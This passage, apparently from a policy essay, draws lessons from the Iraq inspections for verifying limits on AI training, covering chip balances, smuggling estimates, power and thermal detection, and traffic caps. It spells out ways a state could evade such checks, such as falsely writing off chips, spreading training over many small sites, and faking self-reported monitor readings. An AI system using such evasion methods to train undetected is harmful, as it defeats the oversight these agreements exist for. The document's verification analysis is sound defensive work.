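Before the invasion, the US government argued that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant to be centrifuge rotors. In early 2003 the IAEA team checked this claim at the trading company that had invited bids for the tubes. The company opened its files and let two inspectors copy what they needed, asking only that they use paper and toner sparingly because sanctions had made both scarce.

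The tubes' specifications matched the casing of the Medusa, an Italian rocket used by NATO countries, and were unsuitable for centrifuges. The bids also showed that the tubes were cheap, contrary to American claims. Kelley, a director of the IAEA's inspections at the time, concluded that most of the US argument was "bluster."

The team then spent several days searching one trading company after another. French specialists made a bit-for-bit copy of each hard drive to study elsewhere, because reading files on a company's own computer is slow and lets the staff see which search terms interest the inspectors. They put a second copy in a container under an IAEA seal and gave it to the Iraqi government. They also computed a digital fingerprint of each drive, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit. If the IAEA had later produced an incriminating file, Iraq could have compared the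 copies to see whether someone had planted it.

The searches found records of many of the purchases that newspapers had called suspicious, and none of these purchases had anything to do with nuclear work. Ring magnets supposedly bought for centrifuges were for loudspeakers. Like South Africa's ledgers, the records would have been hard to forge because they were spread across several firms that did not expect a search. The searches could not rule out a purchase through an unknown company, but they could clear Iraq of specific accusations. Iraq could not do the same for the anthrax, because no surviving record would have settled the question.

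UNMOVIC's chemical, biological and missile teams declined to take part in the searches. The approaching war ended the searches in March 2003. American investigators later found the sealed drives in Baghdad and asked the IAEA what they were. The IAEA asked for the drives back but never received them. A coalition could use the same procedure on the records of firms that import AI chips, as long as it decides in advance who will keep the copies.

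### Who had to prove what

In February 2003, Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that more than 400 inspections had found only a few empty chemical munitions, but many banned items were still unaccounted for. "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," he said, according to ReliefWeb's *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq*, but he did not rule it out. He said Iraq should hand over the weapons if they existed and present credible evidence if they didn't.

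Blix therefore put the burden of proof on Iraq but did not treat a failure to meet it as proof of guilt. ElBaradei took more of the burden on himself, reporting that his inspectors had found no evidence of current nuclear work and asking governments for any information that would help check Iraq's statements. British foreign secretary Jack Straw replied to both men that Iraq had failed to account for thousands of tons of chemical weapons and their ingredients.

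US Secretary of State Colin Powell went further in March. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he argued that the Council must not let Iraq "shift the burden of proof onto the inspectors." For him, the question was whether Iraq had made a strategic decision to disarm, not "clusters of unanswered questions." He regarded UNMOVIC's list as a record of twelve years of deception. He cited further information that cast doubt on the IAEA's conclusion about the tubes, and pointed out that the IAEA had been close to clearing Iraq in 1991, when the country did have a nuclear program.

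Powell was right about 1991, and Iraq's record justified a demanding standard. But he was testing Iraq's intentions, which no inventory could establish. By 2003, the lack of destruction records was also weak evidence about whether Iraq still had the weapons, because it would have had no such records whether it had kept the weapons or had destroyed them together with the papers in 1991.

Some of those involved also had reasons to leave small issues open. Kelley describes a comfortable relationship between 1995 and 1998, when the IAEA team and the Iraqi office that dealt with it each existed because of the other, and minor progress kept both employed. By 2002, he writes, his team had concluded that nobody at the CIA cared what it was doing "as long as it justified sanctions." In the late 1990s the Clinton administration had made it known that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam was in power.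 This is evidence of motive and indifference, but it doesn't show that anyone ordered inspectors to keep a question open. Still, an Iraqi official could reasonably have concluded that answering the next question would not end the sanctions.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of weapons experts, could go anywhere in occupied Iraq. Its first head, David Kay, reported in October 2003 that the group had found remnants of weapons programs, including a secret network of laboratories with equipment suitable for chemical and biological research. It had found no weapons, according to the Acronym Institute. Kay's successor, Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector, published the final report on 30 September 2004.

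Duelfer concluded that between the two wars Saddam had chosen not to possess banned weapons in militarily significant amounts. PBS reports that Duelfer had expected to find more. The group found no evidence for some US officials' theory that Iraq had sent weapons to other countries. The 10,000 litres of anthrax that UNMOVIC presumed to exist never turned up. Kelley says the group also confirmed nearly all of the IAEA's findings about the nuclear program.

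Even so, Duelfer's report allowed for a small possibility that some weapons remained, as the Iraq Inquiry notes. Some doubt persisted after more than a year of searching, even though an army controlled the country and many former officials were in custody or available for interview. No coalition checking a sovereign state's AI program would have that kind of access.

### Bluff or fear?

One explanation for Iraq's behavior, given how little it had to hide, is that Saddam wanted his enemies to stay unsure. The Duelfer report's section on *Regime Strategic Intent* finds that he wanted to end sanctions while preserving the ability to rebuild his weapons afterward. Duelfer also testified, according to the Arms Control Association, that Saddam believed chemical and biological weapons had saved him from defeat by Iran and had deterred the United States from overthrowing him in 1991. He also wanted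 to deter Iran in the future. These beliefs would have given him a reason to let the doubt persist.

Kelley rejects this reading. He writes that Iraq made it "abundantly clear" that nuclear work had stopped after 1991 and offered all the help it could to prove it. He suspects that some people promoted the idea of a bluff to discredit the inspections. He knew the nuclear side first-hand, and the trading-company searches support his account. Iraq cooperated less fully in other fields. Its list of people who had worked on chemical weapons had fewer than 132 names, while UNMOVIC knew of more than 325 who had worked at a single site. In almost 500 cases, Iraq had not properly identified the foreign supplier of missile parts.

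The captured recordings are better evidence on this question because Saddam was not speaking to Iran or the United States. In August 1991 he complained to his advisers that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and had received "not even a piece of bread" in return. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new evidence that he was trying to keep rivals guessing. If that had been his policy, he would probably have discussed it with the advisers who had to carry it out. The chapter argues instead that Iraqi leaders feared each admission would bring further punishment, so they admitted only what they thought the other side already knew.

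The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls this problem the cheater's dilemma. She writes in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that both further revelations and continued denial made an end to sanctions unlikely. She adds that Saddam had trouble getting his own officials to do what he wanted. According to the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar she gave, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, he ordered them in August 1995 to cooperate fully with the inspectors, but they kept acting as if they had something to hide. An official who revealed something new, even with permission, risked angering an unpredictable dictator. The Iraq Survey Group likewise found that subordinates acted on what they took to be Saddam's indirect or implied orders.

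*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts her account but argues that it blames Iraqi mismanagement too much. Orders to cooperate might have worked better if the United States had offered a believable way out of sanctions. That criticism is fair for the late 1990s, but it is a weaker excuse for the lying in 1991, when Iraq had barely tested whether honesty would be rewarded.

Fear and poor control explain Iraq's behavior after 1995 better than a bluff does, although Saddam may also have hoped to rebuild his arsenal one day. Frightened officials might hide papers even in a state that had already destroyed its weapons, which weakens a type of evidence that the US government relied on. Before the war, the White House described minders at inspection sites and thousands of security personnel hiding documents, and took this as proof of concealment.

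### Counting weapons or removing the capability

By 2000, Ritter thought the Security Council was applying the wrong standard. Resolution 687 demanded complete disarmament, so inspectors had to account for every weapon and component. He called this quantitative disarmament and proposed a qualitative standard instead, based on whether Iraq still had a meaningful ability to make or use the weapons. By that standard, he argued, Iraq could have been declared disarmed as early as 1997.

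Ritter used the missing mustard shells as an example. The four that inspectors found intact at a storage site held agent that was 94 to 97 percent pure, so the others could still have been dangerous. But a meaningful chemical attack with artillery takes thousands of shells, so a few hundred posed no serious military threat. The risk of new production was harder to dismiss, because an internal UNSCOM paper had warned in 1998 that Iraq could spread the equipment for a chemical weapons plant among civilian factories, where each piece would have a legitimate use. Ritter answered that the pieces were useless for making weapons until someone assembled them in a particular way, which inspectors would recognize. His proposal therefore depended on permanent monitoring, which Iraq would accept in return for the Council lifting sanctions.

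The Iraq Survey Group's findings support Ritter on the weapons, but his argument about capability is more open to dispute. He thought Iraq could not build a viable biological weapons program without a massive infusion of money and technology, but UNMOVIC concluded in 2003 that nothing prevented Iraq from making anthrax on at least its pre-1991 scale. Experts who agree to judge a state's capability can still disagree about what it is. If Duelfer was right that Saddam meant to rebuild once sanctions ended, monitoring would then have been the main obstacle.

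Iraq's missile program offers partial evidence that monitoring worked while it lasted and that the state could take advantage of its absence. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq worked on banned missiles between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. One of them, the Al Samoud 2, flew 183 kilometers in a test, 33 more than the limit. After inspectors returned, they identified the violation and supervised the destruction of 72 of the 76 missiles before the war forced them out.

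Under a qualitative standard for AI, the test would be whether the missing chips could together complete a training run above the agreed limit before anyone noticed, so the tolerable gap would depend on that limit. Ritter's point about assembly applies less well to AI. Chemical equipment has to be rearranged before it can make a weapon, but a data center that serves a large AI model may already have much of the power, cooling and networking it needs to train one.

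## Could a state hide enough chips to keep training?

A state could probably hide enough chips to keep training if the agreed limit is strict and the coalition has to rely on the records that exist today. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a state with a million H100-equivalents would need to hide only a few hundred of them, and outside estimates of China's stock are uncertain by hundreds of thousands. Hiding enough chips would be much harder under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because the state would have to conceal tens or hundreds of thousands of them, along with enough electricity for a small city.

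### The chip balance

Inspectors would begin with a material balance, as they did with South Africa's uranium. For chips it is

expected stock = imports + domestic production − exports − failures − destruction

Inspectors then count the chips at the declared sites. If the count falls short of the expected stock, the state may have hidden chips or lost track of them, or one of the records may be wrong.

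Chips should be easier to account for than uranium because they have serial numbers and don't collect in pipes and filters. With perfect records the balance would be exact, but each term in it depends on paperwork kept by different people.

| Term | Who has records | Where the records fail |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | Chip designers, server makers, customs offices | They identify the first buyer, who may resell |
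| Smuggled imports | Smugglers; prosecutors and journalists, for the cases they uncover | Many cases never come to light |
| Domestic production | Chip factories | The state may control the factory |
| Exports | The seller and the foreign buyer | The buyer may be a shell company |
| Failures | Repair logs, warranty returns | Outsiders can't check a write-off once the chip is gone |
| Destruction | Whoever watched | If nobody watched, there is little left to check |

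Legal imports are the best-documented source of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign companies at over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. This is the most certain of the paper's estimates, because the sellers are public companies whose filings reveal the sales. The range is still wide, mostly because sales of the A100, an older chip, are uncertain. Inspectors who could read the sellers' invoices would get a more precise count than analysts can get from annual filings.

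For domestic production, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes visits to chip factories to determine how many chips they make. That works for future output, but past output is harder to determine because chips are made on silicon wafers and only some of the chips on each wafer work. A factory that processed 10,000 wafers with room for 60 large chips on each made 240,000 working chips if 40 percent were good, and 300,000 if 50 percent were. Inspectors would need the factory's test logs to know which figure was right, just as they needed the fermenter logs in Iraq.

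A state could hide working chips by reporting them as failed. If it has a million chips and reports that 3 percent fail each year, it writes off 30,000 a year. Inspectors can't tell an honest write-off from a false one unless the state keeps the dead chips for them to count. A coalition should ask for this at the start, since few companies would otherwise store broken hardware.

### How many missing chips are too many?

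If a state has acquired one million H100-equivalents but can show inspectors only 970,000, then 30,000 are missing. Each can do about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, so together they can do about 10^24 FLOP a day, or about 9 × 10^25 in 90 days.

With a gap of 3 percent, then, the state could cross the strictest proposed limit in a day and a limit of 10^25 in ten days. It would need just over three months to reach 10^26, and more than two and a half years to reach 10^27. Turning the calculation around gives the largest gap a coalition could tolerate:

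missing chips = training limit / (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × days)

The number of days is how long a hidden site could run before something else revealed it. The table shows the result for a stock of one million chips.

| Training limit (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Share of the stock | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.03% | 80 | 0.008% |
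| 10^25 | 3,200 | 0.3% | 800 | 0.08% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 3% | 7,900 | 0.8% |
| 10^27 | 320,000 | 32% | 79,000 | 8% |

These figures are conservative because they are based on the missing chips all working, sitting together on a fast network and running as efficiently as a commercial cluster. A covert team with a mixture of leftover hardware would get less computing out of them. But the tolerable gap shrinks if the coalition lowers the limit to keep up with better algorithms. Cutting the limit by two-thirds each year would reduce a tolerance of 3 percent to about 0.1 percent after three years.

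A gap shows the most chips the state could be hiding. It is much weaker evidence that the state is hiding any, because careless record-keeping could easily leave 3 percent of a million chips unaccounted for. The coalition therefore needs a rough idea of how accurate chip records are in practice.

### What smuggling reveals about the records

US export controls have in effect tested how well import records can track chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which has given sellers, customs officers and prosecutors reasons to find out where the chips go. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers still brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and the upper end more than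 half.

Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 157,000 chips that left the legal supply chain, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch lowers the total to allow for accusations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. This mainly depends on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion is detected, which Epoch bases partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate is about 530,000.

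The other estimate starts with vendors in China, who can legally sell restricted chips and look for customers openly. Epoch multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives about 700,000 chips.

The agreement between 530,000 and 700,000 is weak evidence that either estimate is right. Both have ranges that span nearly a factor of ten, so they would probably have overlapped anyway. Epoch averaged the two, which it acknowledges narrows the range, but the narrower range is justified only if their errors are largely independent. Earlier estimates are of similar size, but they share a source. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch modeled its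 resale estimate on theirs, and ChinaTalk started from their figure to reach its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch also points out that gray-market sellers are visible because they need customers, while journalists find it harder to learn about a scheme that stays inside one organization. A government's secret training program would be such a scheme, so the share of commercial smuggling that gets discovered is a poor guide to the share of state diversion that would be.

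The Megaspeed case is the closest public example of comparing the chips an organization acquired with the chips found at its sites. The company imported at least 136,000 AI chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at its sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000, leaving a gap of 50,000 chips, or 37 percent. Epoch counts the missing chips as 111,000 H100-equivalents because most seem to be newer models, so inspectors who recorded only the number of chips would underestimate the missing computing power by half. The location of the chips is disputed, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that his company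 had broken no trade laws. The accounting covered only one company, with a cooperative supplier and an interested superpower, and it still had not been reconciled a year later.

A visit from the supplier also reveals little about whether chips were smuggled. One Chinese broker told reporters about a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. The staff were checking that the equipment worked, not whether the customer was allowed to have it. Epoch includes the broker's 2,400 chips in its list of smuggled hardware.

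Outsiders can recover part of the import record without the importing state's help. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. This kind of research is better at finding routes than at producing totals, so a coalition could use it to test whether a declaration mentions the routes it found.

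Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips bring the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. If China declared 1.9 million, Epoch's median estimate, and inspectors found every one, China could still have about 900,000 more if the true total were at the top of the range. Gathered in one place, those chips could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about a month.

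A cooperative government could find out much more than outsiders can. Chinese buyers broke no Chinese law, so they have little reason to hide their purchases from their own authorities, and Beijing could require them to report the chips they have. If Beijing made no serious attempt to do so, the coalition would learn something about its willingness to cooperate.

Even a perfect count would leave out chips that a state rents in other countries. Epoch excludes them from its estimate because US rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad. The United States has since tightened those rules, and chips now need a license if they go to data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). The state's own balance can't show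 this rented computing, so a coalition would have to ask the owners of foreign data centers for their customer lists.

### A diversion planned in advance

A government that plans to cheat on an agreement can start setting chips aside before it signs. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, imagines that the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates with 80 percent confidence that if China began a year before the deal, it could set aside between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation.

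The estimate assumes that the United States competently carries out the policies the group recommends, including controlling the supply of new chips and tracing old ones, and that China runs a competent diversion effort. The figure would presumably be higher if the United States were less competent or the preparation time were longer than a year. The estimate also depends heavily on the standard of "unambiguous evidence". The Megaspeed gap, for example, is 37 percent of the company's imports and has led to a congressional hearing, but it does not meet that standard.

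Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's writing, gives the group's finding as 98.5 percent of existing chips traced. This is presumably the same estimate, because it leaves 1.5 percent untraced, close to the top of the range. The post then concludes that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips would be open to American auditors, which doesn't follow, because the range is a share of the *world's* computing power. At the end of 2025 China had about a tenth of the world total, judging by Epoch's figures, so 1.4 percent of the world's computing power would be about 14 percent of China's, and American auditors there could be missing that much.

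The group expects the world to have around 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times the roughly 20 million in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. On that basis, the diverted share would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. Even 200,000 could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in under five months, so the whole range is worrying if the aim is to keep a state below a fixed training limit.

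The AI Futures Project reaches a more hopeful conclusion because it asks instead whether a cheating state could overtake everyone else. In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 100 million available for AI research in the open. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) gives the group's best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, six times slower (80 percent range: 3.5 to 8). If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with 200 times less computing power would be about 60 times slower. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

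The slowness of a secret project would be less reassuring to a coalition whose members had all stopped training, because even a very slow project would gain on them every month. In *AI 2040*, the open projects resume and keep moving ahead, so a slow secret project falls further behind.

In one respect, the coalition's task gets easier with time. If the world's stock of chips grows tenfold by 2029, those that existed at the end of 2025 will be at most a tenth of the total, so a register that covered only newer chips would include nearly all of the stock. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the group's proposed rules, under which chip factories and their customers would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips.

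*Verification methods for international AI agreements* also proposes tracking each chip's location automatically. One way is for the chip to answer a timed message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometers of the server. Older chips would need an added processor to do this, and designers would have to make tampering difficult for old and new chips alike. Baker also argues from the nuclear record that preparation could reduce the foreseeable problems of checking AI agreements to a level that arms control has managed before. Much of that preparation is administrative work that has to begin years before states sign an agreement.

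### Looking for the buildings

Hidden chips still need electricity. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts before cooling, slightly more than Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate implies. The 30,000 missing chips in the example would draw 39 megawatts, about as much as 32,000 average American homes.

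Power use is therefore a good check on a loose training limit but a poor one on a strict limit. To reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, a site would need about 420 megawatts, and to reach 10^26 it would need about 42. Reaching 10^24 would take only 0.4 megawatts, no more than a large office building uses, and satellite analysts would not find a site that small. Under a strict limit, verification depends almost entirely on the chip balance.

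Converting megawatts into chips is also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes doing this for OpenAI by taking the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year, weighting each model by its power draw in a typical server, and multiplying by an uncertain factor for other equipment. Nobody would know the mix at a secret site. The B200, the H100's successor, draws up to 1,000 watts, compared with the H100's 700, but does more than twice the computing, so a 39-megawatt site could have about 1.6 times the computing power estimated for H100s.

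Almost all of the electricity turns into heat, which the site has to remove. Analysts can therefore look for warm roofs and large cooling plants as well as power lines and substations. They can do this well for sites they already know about. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Such estimates help inspectors check declarations, but this one was for a site that nobody was trying to hide.

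Thermal images are most useful for checking a specific accusation. If an informant claims that a certain warehouse contains 30,000 working chips, and thermal images would reveal such a site nine times out of ten, then finding no unusual heat there cuts the odds that the claim is true by a factor of ten. An honest state can quickly clear itself of a specific accusation, as Iraq did when its trading companies opened their files on the aluminum tubes. To reach a similar conclusion about a whole country, analysts would have to examine every building with a large enough power supply.

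A big industrial country has many smelters, cement works and chemical plants that can draw tens of megawatts day and night. If there are 1,000 such sites and analysts wrongly suspect 5 percent of them, the coalition has 50 false alarms and perhaps one real data center, and someone has to visit the suspected sites to find out which is which.

Governments find it hard to agree on how much doubt to accept. In the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s, Washington and Moscow argued over how many on-site inspections to allow. Both sides' numbers were political judgments about acceptable doubt, and neither came from a technical expert, according to War on the Rocks. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, which would have required inspections.

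A coalition could work out how many visits it needs from how far its other evidence can narrow the list of suspicious sites. If one of 51 sites holds the hidden chips, seven visits chosen at random have a 14 percent chance of finding it, and thirty have a 59 percent chance. If better images cut the list to 14 sites, seven visits would have a 50 percent chance. The coalition's members must also be willing to use the visits, and no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention was willing to do so in Libya's case.

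Suppliers' records can help inspectors narrow the list of possible sites. In the Supermicro case, according to evidence that Epoch quotes, the front company couldn't store or use all the servers it was buying, so most of them had to be going elsewhere. Inspectors could also look for a company that has bought far more transformers and cooling equipment than its declared chips need. Suppliers' invoices are among the better ways to identify a data center. War on the Rocks notes that an agreement could compel a data center to hand over its usage logs once inspectors have identified it.

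### Many small sites

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results at every step, so developers prefer to put them close together on a fast network. Newer methods let groups of chips exchange results with each other less often, so the groups can be far apart. Splitting the chips among distant buildings makes coordination harder and usually reduces efficiency somewhat, but each building draws less power and is harder to notice.

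Spreading the work out also creates more places for inspectors to find. If there are k sites and each has a chance q of discovery, independent of the others, the chance that inspectors find at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^k

A state might split its training across 100 small sites instead of using one large site that inspectors would have a 90 percent chance of finding. If each small site has an independent 2.3 percent chance of being found, inspectors still have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If each has a 0.1 percent chance, that falls below 10 percent. Nobody has good measurements of the chance of finding a small site, so estimates of how distributed training affects detection rest mostly on judgment.

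Inspectors are in a worse position than the formula suggests, for two reasons. The chances of detecting each site are unlikely to be independent, because whatever hides one site may also hide similar ones. Finding a small site also proves less than finding a warehouse with 30,000 undeclared chips, which would be hard to explain. A few hundred chips in a university basement may not be part of anything larger, and inspectors would have to show that they were working with chips elsewhere.

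The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A cluster of 300 would be a violation whatever it was used for, and to comply, a state would have to spread 30,000 chips over 1,875 sites. Universities and small companies would reasonably dislike the rule, but without something like it, inspectors could find part of a hidden program and be unable to identify it as such.

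Distributed training doesn't affect the chip balance, which shows how many chips are missing regardless of where they are. As distributed training methods improve, a coalition should shift more of its effort from looking for buildings to counting chips.

### People who talk

A hidden site also needs engineers, electricians, guards, buyers and officials who know about it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes whistleblower protection among its verification tools, as a way for employees to attest credibly to their employers' claims. This protection can also help an honest state, because an engineer's confirmation that the team has broken up is better evidence than a minister's if the engineer is free to speak.

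If n people know the secret and each has a chance r of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so within t years is 1 − (1 − r)^(nt). With 500 people and an r of one in a thousand, the chance that somebody talks is 39 percent within one year and 78 percent within three. If r is one in ten thousand, those chances fall to 5 and 14 percent. The result depends almost entirely on r, which the state can lower by choosing loyal people and frightening them.

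Domestic whistleblower laws have a serious weakness in this setting because the government promising protection is also the one that would be hiding the chips. Informants would need protection that the suspected state doesn't control, such as asylum for themselves and their families. Hussein Kamel, whose defection prompted Iraq to disclose more about its biological weapons, later returned to Iraq and was killed.

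Informants can also be wrong, or lie for money or revenge. A coalition that offers rewards should therefore pay for things it can check, such as an address, an invoice or a list of serial numbers. Intelligence reports need checking too, since they were incomplete in Libya and wrong in Iraq. A tip is most useful when it helps inspectors decide where to use one of their limited visits.

### Getting rid of surplus chips

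A state that has closed its program may have more chips than its remaining work requires. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes two ways to prevent large-scale training: making sure nobody has the hardware, or monitoring how people use it. It favors monitoring, partly because countries will be more willing to join if they can keep their chips. A state with surplus chips could destroy them in front of witnesses, export them or put them in sealed storage.

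Destruction provides the strongest evidence about the chips destroyed. Inspectors record the serial numbers, watch the shredding and permanently subtract those chips from the balance. They must also test that the chips work, because the state could hand over dead chips and keep the good ones. If 1 percent of a large batch were duds, testing 300 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. But 100,000 surplus chips are worth about $3 billion at 2025 prices (roughly $31,000 per H100-equivalent), so most finance ministers would probably be reluctant to destroy them.

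Exporting the chips recovers some of the money, but the chips still exist, and the evidence that they left is only as reliable as the buyer's records. After the Supermicro case, a sale to a trading company with no data center should count for very little. A sale to a coalition member with its own inspectors is much better evidence, because every chip removed from the seller's inventory then has to appear in the buyer's. The seller could still rent the chips back over the internet, so the buyer would have to monitor its customers.

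Sealed storage is the cheapest option and the easiest to reverse. In 2002 North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex and expelled the inspectors. A state that did the same with a warehouse of AI chips might resume training within weeks, without buying anything, if it still had a suitable building. The danger doesn't fade as the chips become outdated. An H100 loses its commercial value, but it can do as many operations in 2031 as in 2023, and better algorithms may let it achieve more with them.

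Storing the surplus chips under seal makes sense as a first step, because it avoids the mistake inspectors made in Iraq of destroying equipment before studying it. Inspectors can check the stored chips' models and serial numbers against sellers' records, and the state can destroy or sell the chips once inspectors have accounted for the state's full stock.

All three methods apply only to chips the state has declared. A state that shredded 970,000 chips in public and kept 30,000 in secret could still do 10^24 FLOP a day. But the disposal would make those 30,000 harder to hide, because the country would have far fewer legitimate data centers for a secret one to resemble, and the state would have to explain any large cluster that inspectors found.

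## How can inspectors tell that the computers a state keeps are not training frontier models?

A state that gives up frontier training will usually want to keep running its existing models, on chips that could also train new ones. Inspectors could tell the two activities apart by the amount of data that passes between machines, because training with today's methods moves far more of it than running a model does. The difference was easy to see in small tests, but nobody has yet shown that such checks would work against a government determined to defeat them. Reinforcement learning may also be harder to detect than other training, because it consists largely of running the model.

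### What the machines send each other

During inference, when a trained model is in use, the model receives a request as tokens, which are short pieces of text, and sends tokens back. A large model may need dozens of chips, typically a whole rack, and those chips exchange data constantly. But racks answering different users don't need to exchange data with each other.

In training, many copies of the model each process a different share of the data. Each copy calculates a gradient, a list of how far and in which direction to adjust every weight. The copies have to combine their gradients before the next step, or they would become different models.

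Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compare the traffic between racks needed to train and to run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes, and every copy of the model sends and receives that much at each training step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is about 270 gigabytes a second. A rack of 72 chips running the model at 10,000 tokens a second per chip, with two bytes per token, needs only 1.4 megabytes a second. Training needs well over 100,000 times as much traffic between racks.

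### Limits on traffic

The simplest check is to remove the fast cables between the racks and leave only a slow connection. Alternatively, inspectors can install devices that cap how much data passes through each connection. They need to know only the volume, so the traffic can stay encrypted.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured network traffic on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. When they trained small language models across both machines, the traffic averaged one to three gigabytes a second. Answering text requests used about 10 kilobytes a second, and generating images, the heaviest kind of inference they tried, peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second separated training from inference.

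They also tested DiLoCo, a newer method for training across distant sites, with the machines exchanging results only every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which set off the alarm.

This kind of monitoring takes a couple of person-weeks to set up and needs no new hardware. But the software ran on the machines it monitored, so their owner could easily have falsified the readings. Loading a model onto the chips also broke the limit, and inspectors would have to allow for that without creating a loophole.

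Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a sturdier version, which the company has designed but not yet built. Each rack gets its own traffic limiter, and cameras and spot inspections protect the equipment. A router sends each request to a randomly chosen rack, which makes it hard for racks to pass work to one another in a fixed order. Lucid Computing estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. At that rate, a three-month run would take almost 90 years. The company used an AI research tool to produce the estimate, which assumes that a cheating state would use known training methods.

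The slowdown also depends on how low the limit is set. Lucid Computing would allow each rack 125 megabytes a second to leave room for requests that contain many images. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests 100 kilobytes a second for racks that handle only text, which is 1,250 times less. A state that wants to offer image and video services will argue for the looser limit, and the coalition should expect weaker assurance if it agrees.

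Limiting traffic between racks cannot stop training inside a single rack. By Lucid Computing's figures, which deliberately favor the cheater, one modern rack would need about 110 years to do 10^27 FLOP but only about 40 days to do 10^24. Traffic limits therefore work well for enforcing a loose training limit but poorly for a strict one, as does searching for buildings that use a lot of power.

Better training methods could also make traffic limits less effective. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. That suggests decentralized training is hard to scale up, but developers with fast networks have also had less reason to try it.

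### Recomputing a random sample

A traffic limit shows how much data moved but not what it was. To check the content, inspectors can fit a network tap, which copies the signal in a cable to a recording device. The device computes a digital fingerprint of each piece of traffic, as IAEA inspectors did with Iraqi hard drives. The inspectors receive only the fingerprints, and the state keeps the data.

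Later, the inspectors choose some fingerprints at random, and the state must produce the matching requests and answers. A separate computer, cut off from outside networks, runs the declared model on the same requests. If it gets the same answers, the state's answers came from the declared model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such an arrangement, in which the state can't change its records after learning which ones the inspectors want.

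The sample can be very small. Suppose a state's data centers answer a billion requests a day and inspectors recompute one in a million, or 1,000 a day. If the state has replaced k answers with data from a secret training run, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^k

| False answers | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
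| 3 million | 95% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% |

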